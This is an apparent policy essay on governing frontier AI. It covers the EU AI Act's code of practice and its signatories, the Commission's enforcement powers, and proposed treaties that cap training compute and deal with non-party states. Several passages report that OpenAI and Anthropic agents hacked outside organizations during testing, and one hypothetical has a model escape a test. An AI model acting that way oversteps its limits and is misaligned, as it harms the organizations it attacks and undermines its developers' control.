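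Congress could write an antitrust exemption for AI safety. The main argument against one is that rivals allowed to discuss the pace of development would find it easy to discuss prices too, and these rivals would be the largest companies in the industry. Congress could reduce this danger by putting an expiry date on the exemption, sending officials to every meeting, and protecting only the limits that an agency had approved.

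An antitrust exemption would only let willing companies agree. They would still need a way to deal with companies that stayed out, and the most effective might be for Nvidia to stop selling those companies chips. Nvidia could probably do this legally if it decided alone, since a company can usually choose its customers. If it did so by agreement with OpenAI and Google, the excluded companies could sue all three for an illegal boycott unless the exemption covered that too. A statute that directly set the pace of AI development would bind Microsoft and Amazon whether or not they consented, and the companies would not have to agree on anything.

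## The EU code of practice and the companies that did not sign

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, already binds AI companies without their consent, though it sets safety duties and not a pace of development. Since August 2, 2025, it has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, mostly the companies that develop these models and offer them in Europe. A voluntary code of practice gives providers a standard way to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign the code, but the Act still applies to the company.

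### What the law requires and what the code adds

Article 53 of the Act requires the provider of any general-purpose model to document it for regulators and for businesses that build on it, adopt a policy for obeying EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training data. Under Article 55, providers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

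The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company should estimate this number before it starts the main training run. If the estimate is above the threshold, the company has two weeks to notify the Commission. It can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but planned safeguards don't exempt it from the extra duties.

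Article 56 of the EU AI Act provides for codes of practice. Thirteen independent experts drafted this one, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53, and its safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains what a company gains by signing. For signatories, the AI Office, which enforces these rules, mainly checks whether they follow the code. A company that doesn't sign has to report what it does instead and explain why that satisfies the Act, for instance by comparing its measures with the code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. The AI Office also promised that, in the first year, it would not accuse signatories of breaking the law if they needed time to carry out all their commitments.

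The escrow laws that supported the tobacco settlement gave manufacturers a similar choice between joining and making a deposit. But the deposit was a fixed sum per cigarette, whereas the burden of refusing the EU code depends on how many questions the AI Office asks. For a company that already follows most of the code's practices, refusing may mean little more than extra paperwork.

Signatories can withdraw at any time, and the Commission has to invite them to sign again when it updates the code. Withdrawal matters less than it would under a purely voluntary pledge such as the White House Accord, because a company that leaves the code still has to obey Articles 53 and 55.

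### Who signed and who refused

About 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Kroet (2025). By September 2026 the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 full signatories, including the French developer Mistral. Several of the largest companies took different positions on the code and on the White House Accord:

| Company | EU code | White House Accord |
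|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Signed | Did not sign |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | Signed |
| Meta | Refused | Signed |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | Not on the list | Did not sign |

Amazon and Microsoft signed the EU code, which makes refusal inconvenient, but stayed out of the agreement that has no such consequence. This fits the idea that outsiders respond to penalties, but Meta refused to sign the code despite facing the same inconvenience.

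Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced on July 18, 2025 that the company would not sign the code. He said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). The European Commission maintains that the code adds no obligations beyond those in the Act.

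The Commission is formally right, because nobody has to sign. But the Act's duties are broad, and the code turns them into specific practices. If the AI Office asks a company that did not sign to compare its measures with the code's, the code becomes the standard for that company too. Kaplan's complaint therefore has some merit, though refusing to sign does not solve the problem he described.

Meta accepted a separate European code on labeling AI-generated content in August 2026, according to *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (De Biase, 2026). But in September it was still missing from the list of signatories to the code for general-purpose models, and there has been no sign since then that it has changed its mind.

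xAI said in 2025 that it supported the safety chapter but considered the copyright rules an overreach. It must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

The Chinese companies' absence from the list is harder to interpret than Meta's public refusal, partly because the Commission lists only signatories that agree to appear. The Act applies to these companies in the same way if they offer models in Europe. Before doing so, a provider based outside the EU normally has to appoint a representative there as a contact for regulators.

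### The Commission's powers

The AI Office has been able to penalize companies for breaking these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order a recall. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

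*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how evaluations work. The European Commission can ask for a model's source code and its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It can demand as much access as the company's own employees have, and make the company turn off logs that would reveal what the evaluators did. Amodei asked companies to give evaluators similar access voluntarily. The EU can require such access if a company refuses, but its power covers the evaluation of a particular model and does not clearly extend to a permanent presence in the company's offices.

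The Commission must give a company at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings before fining it. In an urgent case, where there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent violation, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

The AI Office has few staff to use these powers. Before the powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, Agence Europe reported. The office can hire independent experts and consult a panel of 60 scientists, but the companies it supervises have far more engineers than it has safety staff.

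### Why signatories may be investigated first

The Commission had sent its first known requests for information by early September. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that some providers did not receive one because officials had already been in close contact with them.

*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked outside organizations that summer. Both companies had voluntarily given documents to the AI Office, which found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The Commission's questions to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

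Unnamed people told Bloomberg that the Commission is preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could begin in December or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing the replies.

The Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the whole code, give companies that refused it only weak evidence that signing brings no benefit. Of the five best-known American developers, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are full signatories and Meta and xAI are not, so two chosen at random would both be full signatories 30% of the time. The Commission was also responding to known incidents, not choosing at random. It has not published a full list of who received its requests, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta has had to answer more questions than Google.

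The planned investigations show that signing the code doesn't protect a company after something goes wrong. Companies have less reason to sign as a result, but the code is more useful to everyone else, because if signing had given OpenAI and Anthropic immunity, a careless company would have had the strongest reason to sign.

A more serious concern is that other companies will have a reason to stay quiet about incidents if only disclosed ones lead to an investigation. Both companies had disclosed theirs publicly. The AI Office has some protection against this. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents, and employees can report possible violations to the office through a confidential channel, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). However, it is disputed whether the reporting duty covers an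 accident during testing.

### Companies that stay out of Europe

The Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Parliament and the member states kept that rule when they amended the Act in July 2026, as the text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) shows. Like the EU's carbon border charge, the Act gives the EU little power over a company that sells nothing in Europe.

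A developer can also explicitly exclude Europe. If the exclusion is clear and another business then brings the model into the EU as part of a product, that business normally becomes the provider, according to the law firm Freshfields. The provider's duties then fall on a business that didn't train the model and may not know how to test it.

Companies have withheld models from Europe before. In 2024, Meta's license for its image-processing Llama 3.2 models gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU. Meta's main concern at the time was European privacy law, so this is evidence that companies will withhold models, but not that the AI Act causes them to do so.

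More recently, Meta launched its Muse agent in the United States on September 8, 2026, and in the EU three months later, according to StartupCafe's *Meta (Facebook) lansează Muse AI în Uniunea Europeană* (2026). The delay may have been unrelated to the Act. But Meta evidently still wanted European customers after refusing the code, which gives the Commission some influence over it.

That influence depends on how much the European market is worth. Suppose a company makes €4 billion a year in Europe and €20 billion elsewhere. It would accept testing and reporting duties that cost €500 million, but if the EU told it to slow down all its research, at a cost of €6 billion, it would do better to leave. Companies may therefore accept moderately expensive safety rules to keep access to the European market, but probably not a strict worldwide limit on AI development.

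Leaving the EU market would also protect Europeans less than it seems. An agent running on an American server can break into a computer in Paris even if nobody in France can buy the model. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether their agents hit any organizations in the EU.

### Models anyone can download

Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Act covers free downloads if a company supplies them to Europeans as part of a commercial activity. A Chinese company that puts its weights online for free to promote its paid services can therefore be a provider under the Act.

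Enforcement is harder for open-weight models. If the Commission orders OpenAI to cut off European users, OpenAI can do so because its model runs on computers it controls. But if a developer takes down an open-weight model, people who already have it can keep using and sharing it. The Commission may also struggle to collect a fine from a developer with no offices or sales in Europe.

Open-weight models can also fall below the threshold for the strictest rules. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters to process each of its 14.8 trillion units of training text. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per unit, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. It still competed with the leading American models of the time. Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can further reduce the computing power a developer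 needs.

The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk because of its capabilities. Unless the Commission does so, an open-source model of that size is exempt from most of the documentation rules if its license and terms meet certain conditions.

### Research before release

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, because both happened during testing.

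The Commission reads the Act more broadly. Under its guidelines, a model's life begins with its main training run, and the provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk from then on. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

Suppose a company trains a model in January, the model escapes from a test in March, and the company releases it in Europe in June. On the Commission's reading, the company already had to control the risk in March. The lawyers would answer that in March the model was still a research project, which the Act did not cover. The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the law better, since a company can't manage a model's risks properly if it starts on the day of release, but the wording of the Act more clearly supports the lawyers. The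 guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

Even the Commission's reading may not cover a model that never reaches the European market. A company could use its strongest system only for its own research and sell Europeans a weaker one. The stronger system might be more dangerous, especially if it was helping to build its successor. To control it reliably, the EU would need help from the government of the country where the company trains it.

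## Proposed treaties to limit frontier AI, and the states outside them

Controlling models that companies train abroad would require an international agreement. By December 2026 governments had signed several documents about frontier AI, but none limited how powerful a model anyone may train.

### What governments have agreed so far

The September call for control of frontier AI models is still open to other countries. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day after it opened, and Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, gives 22. The text on the Finnish president's website asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. But it only "calls for" these steps, so a signatory that did nothing would not break a promise. The United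 States and China did not join. According to Aguirre, President Trump, at the UN that same week, rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

On November 9 six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a declaration in Paris with firmer wording. The Canadian Prime Minister's version, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), commits them to a common framework for testing frontier models, to publishing the non-sensitive results, and to following safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, so a country with weak standards takes on little. The Élysée's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), also lists verification among the areas that urgently need results, which the Canadian version leaves out.

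China has started its own organization, the World AI Cooperation Organization. On July 16, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, also names Brazil, Serbia and Cuba. Xinhua reported that by November the organization had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, through a decision of its legislature. The organization's stated aims are cooperation, global governance and, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), wider access to AI technology. None of these aims would stop a member from training a larger model. Kazakhstan also signed the September call, so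 a country can join both groups.

The United States and China have also agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, which lets each government warn the other but does not limit what either one builds. Such limits appear only in drafts that researchers have written.

### A draft led by the United States and China

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers think superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose to halt progress towards it, potentially for decades, until people know how to control it. The limits depend on how many arithmetic operations a training run uses:

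| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Approval in advance, then monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ operations | Prohibited |

Uses such as medicine and self-driving cars are exempt. The ceiling of 10²⁴ operations is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and DeepSeek-V3 used more than three times that ceiling in 2024.

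To enforce the ceiling, the treaty would require members to move every large group of AI chips into declared facilities that inspectors can visit, within 120 days. A group counts as large if it is more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of these chips would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore train a small model but would struggle to train a prohibited one.

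The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. After four years at that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁴ operations using about 1.2 × 10²², close to the level that needs no approval. Without the research ban, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers.

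An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would run the treaty by consensus. The two could amend it without any other member's agreement. American and Chinese inspectors would each have to approve any training run above 10²² operations in any member country, so a French or Indian company would need China's permission to train a medium-sized model. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement on the grounds that it reflects who leads in AI, and a council of two can act faster than one of 190. But India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it gave five countries a privileged position, and this draft would give such a position to only two.

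The draft's fifteen articles include no minimum participation clause or other rule on when the treaty takes effect. If negotiators left that gap, the Vienna Convention's default rule would let any negotiating state block the treaty from taking effect.

### What the draft would do to non-parties

Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to join because they see superintelligence as a weakest-link problem. Several articles therefore apply to countries that have not signed:

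| Article | Effect on a non-party |
|---|---|
| I | Members must help, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to prevent superintelligence there |
| VI | Members normally refuse to sell it AI chips or the equipment to make them |
| X | The treaty encourages members to cooperate in detecting dangerous AI work there, but does not oblige them to |
| XII | Members may sabotage, seize or bomb its AI facilities as a last resort |
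| XV | A state that leaves remains subject to Article XII |

Under Article VI, members would also need the treaty organization's permission to sell an outsider any other chip made with 28-nanometer or finer technology, which dates from around 2011. This rule would cover the main processors in most phones and laptops. Outsiders could still rent AI chips in member countries, where inspectors would monitor how they used them, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members could end this access too.

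Article XII allows force when there is "credible evidence" that anyone is trying to build superintelligence or is about to. Members should first try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council unless there is no time. A member that attacks must explain publicly what it has targeted and what would make it stop, and it may not use the attack to seize territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate.

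But a non-party has made no such promise. The UN Charter prohibits the use of force except in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval. The draft relies on self-defense, but the Charter refers to an armed attack, and many governments reject that a state can strike first against a threat that may be years away. A non-party whose data center was bombed would probably regard itself as the victim of aggression, whatever the members had agreed.

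Enforcement is weaker against the two leading members, the United States and China. The council can order a member to give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend force under Article XI, and it can send inspectors to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice. But these steps require consensus, so either country can block an inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both use their own intelligence agencies to verify compliance. If either cheated, the other's remaining options would be to withdraw from the treaty or to attack a nuclear power.

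The proposal deliberately makes withdrawal difficult. A member must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. This would prevent a country from leaving with technology it had acquired as a member, as North Korea did when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The rule would work on a small country that complied, but the United States would be unlikely to surrender its data centers to a council whose only other member was China.

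### An agreement that expects to end

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes a less complete membership. NATO's members and China sign, while some countries with much weaker but not negligible AI capabilities stay out. The signatories cannot switch off one another's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. They cap the computing power used for each training run, as in the earlier draft, but better data and algorithms would still make models more capable.

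| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Expected members | United States and China first, then nearly everyone | NATO members and China |
| Duration | Unlimited | 5 years, with a possible 2-year extension |
| Notice to withdraw | 12 months | 4 months |
| What a departing state gives up | Large chip clusters and chip-making equipment | Nothing specified |
| Answer to an outsider that catches up | Deny it chips, then use force if necessary | Press it to join, or withdraw |

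During the first five years, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. The conditions would have to address uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and major harm to society. If the members had not agreed on them by the end of that time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

Finke bases the notice period for withdrawal on how quickly a country outside the agreement could build a data center after obtaining enough chips to train a model at the cap. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice. If there were no such country, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause.

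A four-month notice period for withdrawal may still be too long. Suppose an outsider starts building on January 1, and a member detects the project and gives notice on March 1. The treaty stops binding that member on July 1. If construction takes a year, the member has six months to get ahead before the outsider finishes. If construction takes four months, the outsider finishes two months before the member can respond. Members would then need to detect the project almost immediately, which is one reason to monitor chip sales as well as construction sites.

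Finke also suggests that an outsider's progress could count as a fundamental change of circumstances under the Vienna Convention, the same argument Ukraine could make for suspending the landmine ban. But if the negotiators had set the notice period with outsiders in mind, they would find it hard to claim later that they had not foreseen such progress.

Finke's assumed membership has gaps. Taiwan and South Korea, which make most of the world's advanced AI chips and the memory used with them, do not belong to NATO. Besides China, five of the nine countries with nuclear weapons are also outside NATO. For Taiwan, Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement like the one under which it already accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

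### How long until an outsider catches up?

An outsider's growth puts a rough limit on how long members can hold back without losing their lead. Suppose it has a fraction f of the computing power that the cap allows, and multiplies that amount by g each year. After t years it has f × gᵗ, which equals the full cap when:

t = ln(1/f) / ln(g)

If the outsider starts with a hundredth of the cap and triples its computing power every year, it reaches the cap in ln(100)/ln(3), or about 4.2 years, which is within Finke's five-year first phase. To stay below the cap for five years, the outsider would have to start below 1/243 of the cap, or grow by no more than about 2.5 times a year. For seven years, the figures are 1/2,187 and 1.9.

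Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. If both countries paused, the next developer would need perhaps a couple of years. By the formula, a two-year gap at threefold annual growth means that this developer starts with about a ninth of the leaders' computing power.

Members could delay the date the outsider catches up by raising the cap gradually. If they raise it by 50% a year while the outsider triples its computing power, the outsider gains on them by a factor of two each year and needs about 6.6 years to catch up. But the members would then be building stronger AI mainly to stay ahead, continuing the race they had agreed to stop, though more slowly.

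Dangerous AI may also require more computation than the cap allows. If it requires ten times as much, the outsider in the first example would need another 2.1 years after reaching the cap. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap partly to create this buffer, but more outsiders can reach a low cap quickly. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trained its Falcon 180B model in 2023 with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly four times the proposed cap. It rented the computers from Amazon, so a treaty that controlled rented chips could have stopped the training.

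### Chips, distillation and open weights

The calculation depends on what outsiders can buy, copy or download:

| Situation | f | g | Years to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1/100 | 3 | 4.2 |
| Chip controls halve the growth factor | 1/100 | 1.5 | 11.4 |
| Distillation cuts the computing needed by a factor of five | 1/20 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Both | 1/20 | 1.5 | 7.4 |
| The outsider's algorithms also improve threefold a year | 1/100 | 9 | 2.1 |

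Chip controls mainly reduce g. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and the supply chain is narrow enough to make such controls practical. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. AI chips usually last only a few years. If an outsider's chips wear out faster than it can replace them, g falls below 1 and the outsider never reaches the cap.

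Export controls do not remove the chips an outsider already owns, and they give it a reason to make its own. China is building a domestic supply chain. Controls may reduce g for several years and then allow it to rise again. The table does not show this because it assumes constant growth rates.

Distillation reduces the computing power an outsider needs, so it has the same effect in the formula as a larger f. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

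In talks that July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026). An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. American companies could slow their rivals considerably by detecting and blocking suspicious accounts if the US official is right, but much less if the other two are.

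Both drafts assume that China joins, so the agreement would cover these six companies. But a company in a country that stayed out could also use distillation. In the table, this saves the outsider 1.5 years when its computing power grows quickly and 4 years when chip controls slow that growth. Members therefore have more need to protect their models from copying when chip controls work well.

A model copied by distillation is rarely much better than the original, so if members stop improving their models, an outsider can use distillation to catch up but not to get far ahead.

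Open-weight models are harder to contain, since there is no account to block. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and developers had released many of them openly. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot recall these models, and propose only to limit how much further training members can do on them. A non-member could ignore that limit and use its own computing power to improve a model that someone else had paid to train.

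If a ban on research stops members from improving their algorithms while an outsider keeps improving its own threefold a year, the outsider gains from better algorithms as well as more chips, and matches the members in 2.1 years instead of 4.2. It would probably progress more slowly than that, because member countries would no longer publish research it could copy. The size of the slowdown is hard to predict and depends on how many skilled researchers move there.

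### Trade limits and blacklists

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues proposed that a new international organization certify countries that regulate AI properly. Certified countries would refuse to import goods that depended on AI from uncertified countries, and would not export chips or other AI inputs to those countries. Similarly, in aviation, the United States can stop a country's airlines from adding flights if that country's safety oversight falls short.

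Like the trade bans in Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, these limits would become stronger as more countries joined. Violations of the import ban would be hard to detect, as with the proposed ban on electronics made with CFCs, so the chip ban is more practical. The plan also doesn't cover military projects, which may be the most dangerous and have no customers that a trade ban could cut off.

Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, would instead exclude individual companies from a market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements. A government can do this without a treaty, and developers that meet the requirements are not penalized for another company's failures. But a company can avoid the penalty by staying out of that market, as the EU has found.

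Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, has suggested copying the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The task force has about 40 members but assesses more than 200 countries and territories. It places those with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" and the worst on a blacklist, which has included North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. Banks become more cautious about dealing with listed countries. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

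A graded list has some advantages over a trade ban. It can include non-members, so countries can't avoid being listed by refusing to join. A listed country also knows what it has to fix. Pakistan, for example, left the Financial Action Task Force's grey list in 2022 after four years of reforms.

The Task Force has had less success with countries that are powerful or determined. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but put it on neither list, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. North Korea has stayed on the blacklist for years without changing its behavior. The method works partly because most countries need foreign banks every day, whereas a developer that already has its chips can train a model without much further help. An AI blacklist would therefore need to make chip makers and cloud companies as cautious as banks before the outsider had stocked up on chips.

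### Sharing the benefits

Members could also offer outsiders an incentive to join. Under the Scher draft, members can buy AI chips and use them under supervision, and the treaty organization would normally approve the sales. This resembles the promise of civilian nuclear power in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

In June 2026, the G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). If the United States made such access conditional on accepting safety limits, many countries that could never build a frontier model themselves would probably agree.

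The offer is less attractive if a country can get AI elsewhere without accepting limits. The World AI Cooperation Organization also promises wider access, and open-weight models are free. Unless China attached the same conditions to its own technology, countries could refuse the treaty and still get most of its benefits.

Shared technology can also help a country that later leaves the agreement. A country might join, buy chips for five years and then withdraw. The Scher draft treats chip-making equipment more strictly than chips because a factory can keep producing them long after its owner withdraws. The council must unanimously approve any transfer of that equipment, even between members, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group tries to keep the most sensitive nuclear technology from spreading. Sharing access to AI models carries a similar but smaller risk, because a partner could distill them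 into models of its own.

As with other side payments, a generous offer encourages countries to wait for a better one. The countries closest to building frontier AI would have the most bargaining power, so the payments would tend to go to those that had already invested in the technology.

### Sabotage and force

If an outsider refuses money and gets around the chip controls, members may try to stop it physically. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rival powers would do this even without a treaty. They expect that any state close to dominance in AI would face cyberattacks on its project, and possibly strikes on its data centers, and that this prospect would deter states from seeking dominance.

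The largest data centers are hard to hide and easy to damage. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find any data center with about 10,000 or more H100 chips. They are less sure about those with 1,000 chips, and one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. The most powerful projects would therefore be the easiest for an attacker to find, as long as they still needed many chips in one place.

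The record of sabotage and military strikes against nuclear programs is discouraging. The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli operation, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges around 2010. In June 2025 both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites because the program had continued. Sabotage can delay a program, but attackers may have to repeat it for as long as the target state wants the technology. AI developers can also copy their models and algorithms to another country before an attack, which nobody can do with enriched uranium.

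Coercion is also least believable against the most capable outsiders. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have nuclear weapons and could all remain outside Finke's coalition. A member might bomb a small country's data center, but it would attack one in India only if it feared superintelligence very much. Evidence would also be hard to get. In 1938 Britain and the United States could not prove what Japan was building in its shipyards, and it is harder to prove what software runs inside a foreign building. A member could start a war by mistakenly attacking a data center that was only serving customers.

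If powerful states would attack in an emergency anyway, explicit rules might still be better than none. Requiring states to try sanctions first, name their target and say what would make them stop could prevent some mistakes. But the rules could also make attacks seem more acceptable, especially when the council that reviews the attacks consists of the two countries most able to carry them out.

### Do states that understand the danger need enforcement?

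Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* suggests a much easier solution to the problem of holdouts. If states that understand the danger prefer mutual restraint, treaty members would mostly need to inspect and reassure one another. They would need trade bans or bombing only against a state that misjudged its own interests.

The way states treat other dangers gives the argument some support. No government needs a penalty to stop it from releasing smallpox on its own population. The argument also explains why Scher and colleagues expect nearly every country to join once its leaders understand the risk, though they concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025.

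A government that understands AI is dangerous will still prefer restraint only if it thinks the danger outweighs the benefits of winning the race. Suppose it values winning safely at 1, losing control of the AI at −10, and restraint at 0. If it puts the chance of losing control at q, racing is worth (1 − q) − 10q, or 1 − 11q, so it prefers restraint only if q is above 1/11, about 9%. Many experts put the risk of human extinction from AI at around 10%, according to Scher and colleagues. A government that accepted 10% as its chance of losing control would hold back, but one that believed its own engineers could reduce it to 5% would race, even though both might sincerely describe the danger as serious.

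Governments that agree about the danger may still not trust each other to hold back. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state, racing is worth 0, and holding back while a rival races is worth −90 because the rival may dominate it. The state should hold back only if it is more than 90% sure that the rival will too. Inspections can give two countries with large, visible data centers that confidence. They are less useful if the next breakthrough might come from a small group using ordinary computers, or from a country that has not admitted inspectors.

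*The Manhattan Trap* is therefore most convincing about the United States and China, which have the most to lose from a race and the best means of watching each other. It is less useful for weaker countries outside an agreement. Such a country may see little to lose by trying to build frontier AI, particularly if the leaders have stopped and it never expected to win otherwise. Governments also change their minds, as the United States did in the UN votes on autonomous weapons, and a treaty meant to last decades would have to survive many such reversals. Even an agreement between governments that take the danger seriously would need chip controls and some penalty for outsiders, though probably fewer threats of force than the Scher draft contains.
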